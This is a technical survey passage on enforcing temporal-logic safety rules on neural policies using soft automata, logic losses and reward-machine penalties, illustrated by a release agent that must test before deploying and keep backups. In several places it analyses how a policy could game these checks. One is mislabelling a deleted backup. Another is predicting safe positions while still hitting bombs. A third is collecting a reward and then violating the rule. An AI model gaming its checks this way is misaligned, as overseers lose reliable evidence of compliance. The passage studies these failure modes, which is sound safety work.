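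The weighted version can also find the single most probable trace that obeys the rule, by taking the maximum instead of adding. In one example, the classifier's best guesses are b and then a, which breaks the rule because no b follows the a. The most probable compliant trace is b b, so the classifier probably misread the second observation. Casone and Peñaloza illustrate this by hand calculation and report no experiments. The acceptance probability also depends on the classifier's confidences being accurate, so an overconfident classifier will produce an overconfident verdict.

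### Learning the automaton as well

In all these methods, the engineer supplies the rule and the matrices stay fixed during training. Umili and Capobianco first built *DeepDFA* in 2024 for the opposite problem, learning an automaton from traces labelled "accepted" or "rejected". In that case the matrices have to be learned, and gradient descent can't move an entry from 0 to 1 in small steps if only those two values are allowed.

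Every row starts as a probability distribution and gradually sharpens during training. The model divides each row by a number called the temperature, then applies a softmax. The temperature starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.999 after each pass through the data. As it falls, each row approaches a single 1 with zeros elsewhere, so the trained model becomes an ordinary DFA that people can inspect.

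On seven standard small languages, the method recovered automata with perfect test accuracy and the correct number of states, even with 1% of the training labels flipped. On random DFAs with 10 to 30 states, its average accuracy over the best five of ten runs was at least 99.9% with clean labels. With 1% of the labels wrong, the average over all ten runs was between 93.6% and 99.6%. An exact search method ran out of memory on the 30-state automata, and on every random automaton once the labels contained errors.

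The 2026 version keeps the softmax even when the rule is known, and sets the parameters to the DFA's zeros and ones. The softmax then leaves the predictions unchanged only at a low temperature, although Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco write that it makes no difference to them in this case. At temperature 1, a softmax turns the row (1, 0, 0, 0) into about (.475, .175, .175, .175), which gives a very different automaton. An implementation for a known rule can avoid this by omitting the softmax or setting the temperature close to zero.

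### Experiments with sequences of images

Most tests of these automata don't involve a policy. Instead, a network has to classify sequences of images by whether they obey a rule. It is given the rule and a yes-or-no label for each whole sequence, but no labels for individual images. The gradient passes back through the soft automaton and trains the network to recognise the symbols.

In the 2022 experiments, Umili and colleagues tested 20 rules from the Declare catalogue on sequences of one to four images, using handwritten zeros and ones as the two symbols. The comparison system had the same image network followed by an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, which had to learn the rule from the labels. The fuzzy automaton did better on all 20 rules with the full training set, and on 19 with a set restricted to 15% of the images. When an image could contain both symbols or neither, it did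 better on 18.

The 2026 DeepDFA experiments used a similar set-up with longer test sequences. The networks trained on sequences of up to five images and classified sequences of 10 and 15. On average over 20 rules, DeepDFA was more accurate than an LSTM, a GRU (another recurrent network) and a Transformer. It was also clearly more accurate than the fuzzy automaton and slightly more accurate than NeSyA. These averages cover only the seven runs out of ten with the best training accuracy, which probably inflates the results for all the methods.

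These comparisons show, unsurprisingly, that knowing the correct rule helps, since the automata had it from the start and the recurrent networks had to learn it from examples. A better test of the soft automaton itself is to compare it with other systems that have the same rule. Manginas and colleagues did this with noisy images of emojis, using 100 sequences that obeyed each rule and 100 that broke it. The table gives test accuracy for NeSyA and then for the fuzzy automaton. Guessing would score .50.

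| Sequence length | 3-state rule | 4-state rule | 6-state rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 / .91 | .98 / .70 | 1.00 / .78 |
| 20 | 1.00 / .77 | .99 / .69 | .99 / .70 |
| 30 | 1.00 / .98 | .94 / .55 | .97 / .50 |

The fuzzy automaton performed worse on longer sequences for the two larger rules, but not for the smallest. It was also much slower to train, taking 86.6 minutes on the hardest case compared with 3.8 minutes for NeSyA.

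This doesn't settle whether fuzzy logic itself is the problem. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) applies fuzzy logic directly to the formula, without an automaton, and reports accuracy as good as that of probabilistic methods, and sometimes better. It also finds that the choice of fuzzy "and" and "or" has a large effect.

The most realistic test uses CAVIAR, a set of staged surveillance videos. The system has to say at each frame whether two people are meeting, moving together or doing neither. A three-state automaton describes how these events follow from simpler activities such as walking and standing close together. Manginas and colleagues' set-up, which the DeepDFA experiment reuses, has only eight training videos and three test videos. The scores are F1, which combines missed events and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, at three learning rates (the size of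 the training steps):

| System | .001 | .0001 | .00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDFA | .53 | .85 | .73 |
| NeSyA | .60 | .85 | .81 |
| Image network + LSTM | .56 | .35 | .15 |
| Image network + Transformer | .40 | .68 | .78 |

The automata have the best scores and use about a tenth of the Transformer's parameters. However, their scores vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of .11 for DeepDFA and .20 for NeSyA at their best setting, so their lead over the Transformer's .78 is uncertain. The experiment had no separate validation data for choosing the learning rate. The automaton also generated the event labels, because the human annotations partly disagreed with it, so the rule was guaranteed to match the labels. Manginas and colleagues advise interpreting the results with caution.

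A high score on sequences doesn't guarantee that the network labels the individual images correctly. Umili and colleagues found that for many rules, swapping the labels zero and one doesn't change which sequences pass. The network then sometimes mislabeled nearly every image while still classifying nearly every sequence correctly. For a rule that every sequence satisfies, it learned nothing about the images. The same risk applies to a policy if the logic loss also trains the network that labels its steps. That network could lower the loss by learning to label a deleted backup as "anything else".

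### Long traces

An untrained policy almost never obeys a demanding rule over a long run. If the release agent gives each of its four symbols a probability of .25 at every step, the acceptance probability P is .0625 after two steps, about .0016 after 20 and about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ after 100. The gradient of P shrinks too, so a loss of the form 1 − P is practically flat and training can't get started.

The logarithm in −ln P largely fixes this, because differentiating it divides the gradient of P by P. For the score of x, the resulting gradient is the probability of x minus its share among accepted traces. That share is always zero, so the gradient is just the probability of x, .25, at every step, whether the run has two steps or a hundred. The loss for Umili and colleagues' fuzzy automaton was one minus the degree of truth, which may partly explain why its performance fell to the level of guessing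 on 30-image sequences.

The logarithm doesn't help if the computer has already rounded P to zero. With 32-bit numbers, this happens to the untrained release agent somewhere after 300 steps. Casone and Peñaloza recommend storing logarithms throughout the calculation when searching for the most probable trace, and this also works for the acceptance probability.

A single verdict on a long trace also contains little information about any one step. *LTLZinc* (2025), a benchmark for learning with temporal rules, compares sequences of 10–20 steps with sequences of 50–100. On one of its tasks, the accuracy of ProbLog, a probabilistic logic system, dropped dramatically on the longer sequences. The CAVIAR videos average 411 frames, but the systems had a label for every frame, so they never had to infer from one final verdict what had happened hundreds of frames earlier.

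Learning the matrices makes the problem worse. Umili and Capobianco report that an earlier model similar to theirs, which didn't sharpen its rows, had vanishing gradients on automata with more than five states. Blurred rows mix the states a little at every step, so the effect of an early symbol fades. When the rule is known, its matrices are fixed and add no blur. Once the policy's symbol probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the effect of an early mistake can then reach the end of the trace undiminished.

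Long traces also take time to process, because the usual implementation runs the automaton one step at a time. Andreoni and colleagues object that an automaton has to work this way, which prevents a graphics processor from handling all the steps in parallel. But matrix multiplication gives the same result however the factors are grouped, so a program can multiply the matrices for steps 1 and 2 while it multiplies those for steps 3 and 4, and then combine the results. This requires multiplying whole matrices together instead of a vector by a matrix, which adds little computation for a DFA with a dozen states and a great deal for one with a thousand.

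## Automaton losses for policies that generate sequences

A policy that generates a sequence chooses each symbol based on the earlier ones, which breaks the soft automaton's assumption that the steps are independent. The acceptance probability is still the total probability of all the traces that obey the rule, but it is much harder to compute because the soft automaton can no longer merge traces that lead to the same DFA state. The policy may assign different probabilities to the next symbol after each of those traces. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) explains that for such models, even computing the probability of a particular symbol at a single later step is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

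Mezini and colleagues replace the exact calculation with two approximate losses. The local loss follows the traces in the training data and checks one symbol ahead at every step. The global loss has the policy generate whole traces and scores them. They built both losses for suffix prediction, in which a network gets the first events of a business case and predicts the rest, up to the end-of-trace symbol.

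### The local loss

During ordinary training, the network goes through a recorded trace and predicts the next symbol at every position. The local loss reuses these predictions. An ordinary DFA runs on the recorded symbols, and at each step t the program looks up which next symbols would lead to a failing state. Call this set B_t. The probabilities of the symbols in B_t add up to the violating mass V_t, and the loss averages over the T steps of the trace:

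V_t = Σ_{a in B_t} p_t(a)

local loss = (1/T) Σ_t −log(1 − V_t)

Mezini and colleagues work through an example with the rule G(a → F b), which requires every a to be followed later by a b, and the recorded trace c a c b, end. Only the end symbol can permanently violate this rule, and it does so only if an a has not yet been followed by a b.

| Recorded so far | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) | p(end) | Violating mass |
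|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | .35 | .15 | .40 | .10 | 0 |
| c | .55 | .25 | .15 | .05 | 0 |
| c a | .10 | .65 | .10 | .15 | .15 |
| c a c | .10 | .15 | .55 | .20 | .20 |
| c a c b | .05 | .10 | .15 | .70 | 0 |

The loss is (−ln .85 − ln .80) / 5, or about .077.

The gradient at the fourth step shows a weakness of the local loss, which trains the network not to stop yet but not what to do instead. The gradient for the score of the end symbol is .20, so gradient descent lowers that score. For a, b and c it is about −.03, −.04 and −.14, so their scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities. The score of c rises most, although only b would repair the trace, so the network has to learn the right symbol from the task loss.

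For the same reason, a low local loss doesn't guarantee that the policy obeys the rule. A release agent that produced o (anything else) forever would never deploy, but its local loss would be zero because it would never enter a failing state. Mezini and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the loss still works well in practice. The recorded traces end, so the task loss presumably discourages endless delay.

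Recorded traces that break the rule cause another problem. Suppose the data for the release agent contain o d t d, which deploys (d) before the tests pass (t). At the second step, the task loss raises the probability of d and the local loss lowers it, which is useful if the d was a recording error. From the third step on, the DFA is in a failing state and every symbol keeps it there, so the violating mass is 1 whatever the network predicts. The loss is then −log 0, which is infinite. An implementation has to cap the loss or skip these steps, and either way the rest of the trace provides no information about the rule.

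### The global loss

For the global loss, the network gets the beginning of a recorded trace and generates the rest itself, N times. The soft automaton computes an acceptance probability P_i for each of the N complete traces, and the loss is

global loss = −log( (1/N) Σ_i P_i )

Sampling whole traces solves the problem of dependent steps, because every sampled symbol already takes the earlier ones into account. But ordinary sampling blocks the gradient, so Mezini and colleagues use Gumbel-Softmax sampling:

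sample = softmax( (log p + G) / τ )

Here p is the list of symbol probabilities, G is a list of random numbers, one per symbol, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is the temperature. Adding G to log p and picking the symbol with the largest total selects each symbol with exactly its probability in p. The softmax replaces this pick with a smooth version that has a gradient.

Suppose the release agent's probabilities are .6 for t, .2 for d, .1 for x (delete backup) and .1 for o, and the random numbers happen to favour d:

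| | t | d | x | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | .60 | .20 | .10 | .10 |
| Random number | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Sample at τ = 1 | .40 | .48 | .04 | .08 |
| Sample at τ = .5 | .39 | .59 | .00 | .02 |
| Sample at τ = .1 | .12 | .88 | .00 | .00 |

The lower the temperature, the closer the sample comes to a definite d. Mezini and colleagues write that at τ = 1 the sample stays close to the policy's own probabilities, but this holds only if the random numbers are small. Here the sample gives d more weight than t, although the policy assigned t three times the probability of d.

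The network then takes the soft sample as its next input. It learned from definite symbols, so a blend of 40% t and 48% d is unlike anything in its training data, and its next prediction may be unreliable. This is a reason to keep the temperature low, but low temperatures make the gradient vary widely from sample to sample, according to *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), which introduced the method. The paper recommends starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training, though not to zero.

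A high temperature causes bias instead. According to *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021), the gradient is correct on average for the smoothed problem but not for the original one with definite symbols. This error can grow over a long trace. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) measured it in simulations that sample at every time step. At τ = 1, the individual gradients agreed closely, but their average drifted further from the true gradient as the simulation went on. At τ = 0.1, the average stayed close to the true gradient, but the individual estimates were noisy. A temperature of 0.5 was a good compromise at every length tested. Mezini and colleagues used 0.7.

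Some bias is useful, as a soft version of the earlier example with three sampled traces shows. With definite symbols, only the trace `a c b`, end passes. With soft samples, that trace scores .80, the one that stops after `a a` scores .02, and the unfinished `a b b b` scores .17, for a loss of 1.11. The unfinished trace scores .17 mostly because its last step gives the end symbol a weight of .2. Gradient descent can increase that weight and so teach the network to stop once it has satisfied the rule.

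*Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes a variant called the straight-through estimator, which uses definite symbols to compute the loss and the smooth version only to compute the gradient. The automaton would then score real traces. But if it rejected all N traces, the loss would be −log 0 again, so this variant would also need a safeguard.

### Choosing between them

| | Local loss | Global loss |
|---|---|---|
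| Symbols the network conditions on | recorded ones | a recorded beginning, then its own |
| Automaton | ordinary DFA | soft automaton |
| Extra work | table lookups | generating N traces symbol by symbol |
| Gradient | stable | noisier, and biased by the temperature |
| Rules | best for safety rules | any LTLf rule |

The local loss trains on recorded symbols, a method called *teacher forcing*. This makes it fast and stable, but the network only learns what to avoid after beginnings that appear in the data. If the deployed policy makes an unusual choice early on, it may reach a situation that the local loss never covered. The global loss trains on the policy's own choices, including its mistakes, so training is closer to actual use. It is also harder to optimise, because one early symbol affects everything the network generates afterwards. Averaging over N traces is meant to reduce the resulting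 noise.

Mezini and colleagues recommend the local loss for safety rules and the global loss for everything else. The local loss can still help somewhat with an eventuality rule. In the worked example above, it could only discourage stopping too early, whereas the global loss can also raise the probability of the missing b.

The local loss can penalize the probability of a rare violation even when no sampled trace contains one, an advantage that Mezini and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a release agent deletes the backup in one run out of a hundred, and N is 10. About 90% of the time, none of the ten sampled traces contains a deletion, so the global loss is close to zero and provides little correction. The local loss still includes the probability of x at every step of every recorded trace, however small it is.

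### Two earlier methods

Ahmed and colleagues also sample from the network, but they avoid Gumbel-Softmax. Their *pseudo-semantic loss* starts with one ordinary sampled sequence, y. For each position i, the program calculates how probable every alternative symbol would be if the rest of y stayed the same. It then treats the positions as independent and adds up the probabilities of all the sequences z that obey the rule:

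pseudo-semantic loss = −log E_y Σ_{z obeys the rule} Π_i p(z_i | y without position i)

E_y is the average over sampled sequences. Ahmed and colleagues compute the inner sum with a logical circuit. For a temporal rule, a soft automaton could compute it instead, because the positions are now independent by construction.

This approximation is much better than ignoring the dependence. For the policy that does "t d" half the time and "d t" the other half, the soft automaton alone returned .25 instead of .50. Under this policy, neither symbol can change while the other stays fixed, so the inner sum is 1 when y is "t d" and 0 when y is "d t". The average is .50, which is correct. But the method is not always exact. If the policy does "t d" and "d t" 40% of the time each, and "t t" and "d d" 10% each, the true answer is .40 and the estimate is about .30.

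This takes a lot of computation because the network has to evaluate one variant of y for each combination of position and symbol. A trace of 50 steps with 52 possible symbols requires 2,600 variants.

The pseudo-semantic loss brought modest to large benefits in experiments. On Sudoku puzzles with ten missing numbers, the share that a recurrent network solved rose from 22.4% to 28.2%. On maps from the game *Warcraft*, the share of valid paths rose from 76.6% to 79.0%. Ahmed and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to avoid a list of banned words. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and measured the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one continuation toxic. This share was 34.1% for the original model, 14.1% after fine-tuning on the model's own non-toxic text, and 9.8% when the fine-tuning also used the pseudo-semantic loss.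 A ban on certain words is a simple safety rule, so this result doesn't show how well the method would handle rules about order.

Ma, Gao and colleagues, in *STLnet* (2020), work with sequences of numbers, such as pollution levels or traffic counts, and with signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for numerical data. When the network predicts a sequence that breaks the rule, a program called the teacher finds the nearest sequence that obeys it. The network then learns from both the recorded data and the correction:

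loss = β × distance to the recorded sequence + (1 − β) × distance to the corrected sequence

In one example, the value must be at least 1 at all four steps and at most 5 at one of the last three. The network predicts 0, 6.1, 7.2 and 0.5, and the teacher changes this to 1, 6.1, 7.2 and 1. The network then trains on the corrected sequence as an ordinary target, so no gradient has to pass through the logic.

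The improvement varied widely. For an LSTM network tested on six kinds of rule, compliance rose from 0.8% to 75.6% for one rule, but only from 59.5% to 61.9% for a rule about unusual events. Compliance reached 100% for every rule when the teacher also corrected the network's predictions during use, because the teacher only returns sequences that obey the rule.

The teacher first lists all the ways to satisfy the formula so that it can find corrections quickly. If a rule allows two options at each of 20 steps, the list can have over a million entries before simplification. When Mezini and colleagues tried STLnet on their own rules, it ran out of memory. They suspect this is because LTLf operators cover the whole trace, while signal temporal logic operators usually cover short intervals. A DFA avoids such a list by storing only the information about past steps that it needs to check the rest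 of the trace.

### Three real process logs

An earlier, simpler version of the global loss used one sampled trace instead of an average. Umili, Paludo Licks and Patrizi tested it in *Enhancing Deep Sequence Generation with Logical Temporal Knowledge* (2024), using artificial data and 25 random combinations of Declare rules. As one would expect from a loss on whole traces, the network's complete suffixes obeyed the rules more often and were closer to the correct ones, though it became no better at predicting the next symbol.

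Mezini and colleagues then used three logs of real data, which record the treatment of sepsis patients (Sepsis), closed problem reports (BPIC 2013) and travel permits (BPIC 2020). Each log has between 547 and 1,665 training traces. They trained LSTMs and Transformers 15 times in every configuration.

To imitate unreliable records, they replaced 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the events in the training data with random ones. At 10% noise, more than half of the training traces in each log still obeyed the rules. At 40%, only 4% of the traces in Sepsis, 35% in BPIC 2013 and 5% in BPIC 2020 did.

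The table shows the results for Transformers at 40% noise when the network always picks its most probable next symbol. The first number in each cell is the percentage of predicted traces that obey the rules. The second is their similarity to the correct traces, based on how many symbols you would have to insert, delete, replace or swap to make them match. Mezini and colleagues define their weight in the opposite direction, so the logic weight w here is one minus theirs.

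| Training | Sepsis | BPIC 2013 | BPIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 63.2 / 68.3 | 91.6 / 91.5 | 85.4 / 85.1 |
| Local loss, w = .25 | 98.6 / 69.5 | 98.6 / 92.9 | 99.6 / 86.1 |
| Local loss, w = .75 | 98.9 / 68.7 | 98.6 / 92.9 | 99.6 / 85.8 |
| Global loss, w = .25 | 95.1 / 70.8 | 100 / 86.4 | 98.1 / 85.9 |
| Global loss, w = .75 | 99.1 / 69.5 | 100 / 81.2 | 99.9 / 86.5 |

Both losses greatly improved compliance, and the local loss did so without reducing similarity on any of the logs. There was less room to improve when the data had less noise. At 10% noise, the Transformer trained on the task loss alone already complied 99.6% of the time on BPIC 2013 and 99.4% on BPIC 2020, but only 90.1% on Sepsis.

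The experiment favours the logic losses because Mezini and colleagues mined the rules from the test traces. They kept the rules that at least 85% of the traces satisfied, then removed every trace that broke any of these rules. The correct answer therefore always obeys the rules, and the logic loss gives the network some information about the test data that the baseline doesn't get. An organisation that wrote its rules before collecting data couldn't be sure that they would fit the data.

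The only baselines are the same networks without a logic loss. A simpler use of the DFA would be to discard the training traces it rejects. At 10% noise this would keep about half of the Sepsis traces, which might be enough, but at 40% it would keep only about 24 traces. Another option is to leave training unchanged and block any symbol that leads to a failing state while the network generates a trace. The experiment doesn't show whether a logic loss does better than either method.

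The LSTMs also needed fewer passes through the training data. On BPIC 2020 at 40% noise, they averaged 1,999 passes with the task loss alone, 885 with the local loss and 578 with the global loss. For Transformers, the difference was usually much smaller. These numbers don't measure computing time, and each pass takes longer with the global loss because the network has to generate whole traces.

### Choosing the logic weight

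A small logic weight produced most of the gain in compliance, and raising it further made little difference. For LSTMs on the noisiest Sepsis data, compliance was 58.9% without a logic loss. A weight of .05 raised it to 92.4% with the global loss and 98.8% with the local loss. With the global loss, every weight from .15 to .95 gave more than 99%.

Similarity, however, could fall sharply when the global loss had too much weight. These are the results for LSTMs on BPIC 2013:

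| Logic weight w | Similarity at 10% noise | Similarity at 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| .05 | 93.9% | 93.1% |
| .15 | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| .25 | 93.9% | 81.9% |
| .35 | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| .45 | 82.7% | 81.3% |

Compliance was at least 99.6% for every positive weight in the table, so measuring only compliance would not reveal the problem. Mezini and colleagues' conclusion that better compliance doesn't reduce predictive quality is mostly true for the local loss. But at 40% noise, the weight they chose for the global loss, .25, lowered similarity by more than nine percentage points on this log. Similarity stayed at around 81% for all larger weights, which suggests that the network settles on a few traces that satisfy the rules but don't resemble the data much.

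Part of the reason may be that the two terms have different scales. The task loss averages over the steps of a trace, while the global loss is the logarithm of a probability for the whole trace. For the untrained release agent from the previous section, the gradient of −log P with respect to the score of x is .25 at every step. If the recorded symbol is not x, the corresponding gradient of the task loss on a 20-step trace is .25 divided by 20. At w = .5, the gradient from the global loss would therefore be about 20 times as large, and the two would be equal at a weight of about .05. Sampling complicates the real calculation, but longer traces should generally need smaller weights. The local loss averages over steps as the task loss does, which may be why it is less sensitive to w.

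It makes sense to start with a small weight for the global loss and raise it while tracking both task performance and compliance. A weight that works for one loss or trace length may not suit another.

### Avoiding bombs in a grid world

Ansarifard and colleagues applied the global loss to policies that control an agent. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't try out actions during training. In their grid world, ColourBomb, the agent loses a little reward with each step, gains reward for reaching a goal and loses reward for hitting a bomb.

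The experiments used a Trajectory Transformer, which predicts the agent's positions itself, and a Decision Transformer, which needs a separate network to predict them. The table compares training without the logic loss (w = 0) to training with the best weight found for each rule.

| Policy and rule | w | Obeys the rule | Reaches a goal | Hits a bomb | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, avoid bombs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.345 |
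| | .4 | 1.0 | .5 | 0 | −1.435 |
| Decision Transformer, reach a goal and avoid bombs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.345 |
| | .9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | .870 |
| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs | 0 | .353 | .018 | .647 | −.929 |
| | .8 | .499 | .027 | .470 | −.792 |
| Trajectory Transformer, reach a goal and avoid bombs | 0 | .018 | .018 | .647 | −.929 |
| | .1 | .047 | .047 | .650 | −.903 |

The logic loss took the Decision Transformer from complete failure to complete success, but it helped the Trajectory Transformer much less. Even the best version of the Trajectory Transformer broke the combined rule in more than 95% of episodes. It hit bombs as often as before, and all of its improvement came from reaching a goal slightly more often.

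The Decision Transformer's perfect scores come from only two or three training runs. Ansarifard and colleagues say they averaged over three random seeds (independent training runs), but elsewhere they refer to "both seeds". They also attribute a goal rate of 0.5 to one seed reaching the goal, which fits two seeds better than three. The policies always choose their most probable action, so each trained policy probably repeats the same episode. A score of 1.0 may therefore mean only that two or three policies each found one good path.

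The results also depend heavily on the weight. For the combined rule, some Decision Transformer runs at intermediate weights avoided the bombs but ran out of time, while others reached the goal. Success became consistent only from w = .6. The Trajectory Transformer did best at .8 for one rule and at .1 for the other. In a preprint of the paper, Ansarifard and colleagues reported that weights up to .4 had no effect on the Decision Transformer for either rule, but in the published version, every positive weight they tried made it avoid bombs when that was the only rule. They chose the best weights using the same compliance scores that they report, which tends to make the results look better than a fresh test would.

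This test is also easy because the reward already encourages everything the rules require. A Decision Transformer that hits a bomb in every episode breaks the rule and fails at its task, so correcting it improves both compliance and task performance. The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a rule conflicts with the reward.

Ansarifard and colleagues call the smaller improvement for the Trajectory Transformer surprising and leave the explanation to future work. One possible explanation is that the Trajectory Transformer can lower the logic loss without changing its actions. Since it predicts the agent's positions itself, it could learn to predict that a dangerous move ends on a safe cell. The automaton would then accept the predicted episode, even though the real agent would still hit the bomb. The Decision Transformer is less able to do this if the separate network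 stays fixed while the policy trains, because it can then change the predicted positions only by choosing different actions. One could test this explanation by comparing the Trajectory Transformer's predicted positions with the agent's actual positions, before and after adding the logic loss.

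## Automaton states as rewards and penalties in reinforcement learning

Training a policy with a loss on generated traces requires gradients to flow from the automaton back to the policy. In ColourBomb, they flowed through a network that predicted the agent's next position. When the policy acts in a real environment, gradients usually can't flow back through that environment. For example, a server that returns "tests passed" doesn't also return the derivative of that result with respect to the agent's command.

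Reinforcement learning works without this derivative. The policy acts, a program returns a number called the reward after each step, and training makes the actions that preceded high totals more probable. A common estimate of the gradient is the average, over many runs, of

G × Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here G is the return, the total reward of the run, and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient requires derivatives only of the policy's log-probabilities, so G can come from any program, including an ordinary DFA that reads definite symbols. The drawback is that the gradient estimate is noisy, because the same return weights every action in the run.

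### Giving the policy the automaton's state

Policies in reinforcement learning usually choose an action from the current state of the environment alone. Suppose the release agent's screen looks the same before and after the tests pass. A policy that sees only the screen must use the same probabilities at every step. If it always chooses t (tests passed), it never deploys, and if it always chooses d (deploy), it deploys untested code, so the best it can do is mix the two. If it chooses t with probability p and d with probability 1 − p, a run of n steps obeys the rule when it starts with t and contains a d later, which has probability p(1 − pⁿ⁻¹). The maximum over p is .25 for two steps and about .81 for twenty, and more training can't raise it.

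The solution is to run the DFA alongside the environment and show the policy both states. It can then choose t in the untested state and d in the tested state, and obey the rule every time. Researchers call the combined system a product. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and a DFA state, and its transition probabilities are

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

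L is the labelling function that turns a step into a symbol, and δ is the DFA's transition table. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses this construction for automata that output rewards. In its example, an agent earns a reward for bringing coffee to an office. Whether the agent has the coffee depends on where it went earlier, so the reward depends on the history of s. Adding the automaton state q makes the reward depend only on the current pair (s, q), as standard learning algorithms require.

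The training program only has to update the automaton state q after each step, without building the whole product. Unlike a probabilistic model checker, it doesn't require the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a).

### Rewards for acceptance and penalties for failure

The simplest signal is a reward R if the DFA accepts the run and nothing otherwise. The expected return is then R times the acceptance probability, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other. Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues prove this in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata* for automata that keep accepting once they have accepted. The release agent's DFA is not of this type, because deleting the backup (x) moves it from deployed to failing. If the program gave the reward on entry to deployed, an agent could collect it and then delete the backup. Giving the reward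 only when the end-of-trace symbol leads to success avoids this.

The proof also leaves out discounting. Most algorithms multiply a reward R that arrives after k steps by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = .9, a plan that always succeeds at step 20 is worth .9²⁰ × R, or about .12R. A plan that succeeds at step 5 half the time and breaks the rule the other half is worth about .30R, so the algorithm would choose the second plan.

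Agents also rarely earn the acceptance reward early in training, because they seldom obey the rule throughout a long run. When a run breaks the rule, the return G is zero, and so is the gradient estimated from it.

A penalty on entering a failing state, by contrast, arrives at the step that broke the rule, and an untrained agent triggers it in almost every run. But, like the local loss, it can't stop an agent from producing o (anything else) forever.

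Some programs end the episode at a failing state instead of subtracting reward. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' office environment, breaking a decoration ends the episode without a reward. This deters the agent only if it could have earned more by continuing. If the agent loses a little reward at every step, as in ColourBomb, it can benefit from ending the episode early.

### Shaping by progress

Shaping adds small rewards for progress, so that the agent doesn't have to stumble on a complete success before it learns anything. A naive bonus for each new DFA state can backfire. If passing the tests and deploying each earn 1, the trace t d x earns 2, although it ends with a deleted backup. Potential-based shaping takes the bonus back when the progress comes to nothing:

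R′ = R + γ Φ(s′, q′) − Φ(s, q)

The potential Φ is a number for each product state, higher for states closer to acceptance. Suppose Φ is 0 for untested, 1 for tested, 2 for deployed, and 0 for both success and failing. With γ = 1 and a reward of 10 for success, three runs earn the following:

| Run | Shaped reward at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| t d, end | 1, 1, 8 | 10 |
| t o, end | 1, 0, −1 | 0 |
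| t d x | 1, 1, −2 | 0 |

The totals are the same as without shaping, but the agent now gets some credit right after the first t. The intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves the original return plus Φ at the last state (discounted, if γ is below 1) minus Φ at the first. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so if Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, shaping doesn't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved a theorem to this effect in 1999. Balakrishnan and colleagues rely on it, but their potential is zero only in accepting states, so a run that times out close to the goal loses less than one that times out far away. This can't displace a policy that always succeeds, but if no such policy exists, it could change which policy is best.

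The potential can come from the automaton itself. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes solving the automaton as a small decision problem of its own. For the release agent, with γ = .9 and a free choice of symbols, the deployed state has value 10, tested 9 and untested 8.1. If these values serve as Φ, an agent in the untested state earns .9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 for making progress with a t, −.81 for delaying with an o, and −8.1 for violating the rule with a d.

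Distance in the automaton can be a poor measure of distance in the environment. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested an earlier method whose potential depends only on the automaton. When an agent on a grid had to reach one region, the method did no better than a plain reward on acceptance, because the automaton doesn't change state until the agent arrives. In another task, the agent could visit either regions A, B and D or just C and D. The route through C is shorter in the automaton but harder on the map because of walls, and the earlier method did much worse than the plain reward. Their own potential also includes the distance on the map to the next region. On a 25 × 25 grid with three regions to visit in order, the agent learned successful policies with this potential, but had learned nothing useful after 50,000 training iterations with either the plain reward or the automaton-only potential.

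### When the task pays more than the penalty

Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it doesn't help if the best policy breaks the rule. Suppose the release agent earns 10 per run when it tests before deploying and 16 when it skips the tests, because it ships sooner. With a penalty of 4 for skipping, the agent still earns 12 by skipping, so it skips. With a penalty of 8, skipping earns only 8, so the agent tests. If the task rewards are later doubled but the penalty stays at 8, testing earns 20 and skipping earns 32 − 8 = 24, so the agent skips again.

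Rare violations need much larger penalties. If a shortcut adds 1 to the reward for each run but deletes the backup in one run out of a hundred, a penalty of 50 lowers the average reward by only 0.5 per run. The penalty would have to exceed 100 to outweigh the gain from the shortcut.

Instead of guessing the penalty, an engineer can set a limit d on the average cost of violations and let the program adjust the penalty. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive the costs from an automaton and update a multiplier λ after each round of training:

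λ ← max(0, λ + α (measured cost − d))

The program subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, and α sets how fast λ changes. Suppose each violation in the example has a cost of 1, with d = .01, α = 1 and λ starting at 4. Skipping the tests gives a higher net reward as long as λ is below 6, so the agent skips every time and λ rises to 4.99, 5.98 and 6.97. Testing then gives the higher net reward, so the violations stop and λ falls by .01 per round. After 98 rounds it drops below 6, and the agent skips again for a round. The agent meets the 1% limit on average, but only by switching between long runs with no violations and rounds where it always violates the rule. A real policy changes more gradually, which smooths out these swings. If the task rewards doubled, λ would rise past 12 without manual adjustment.

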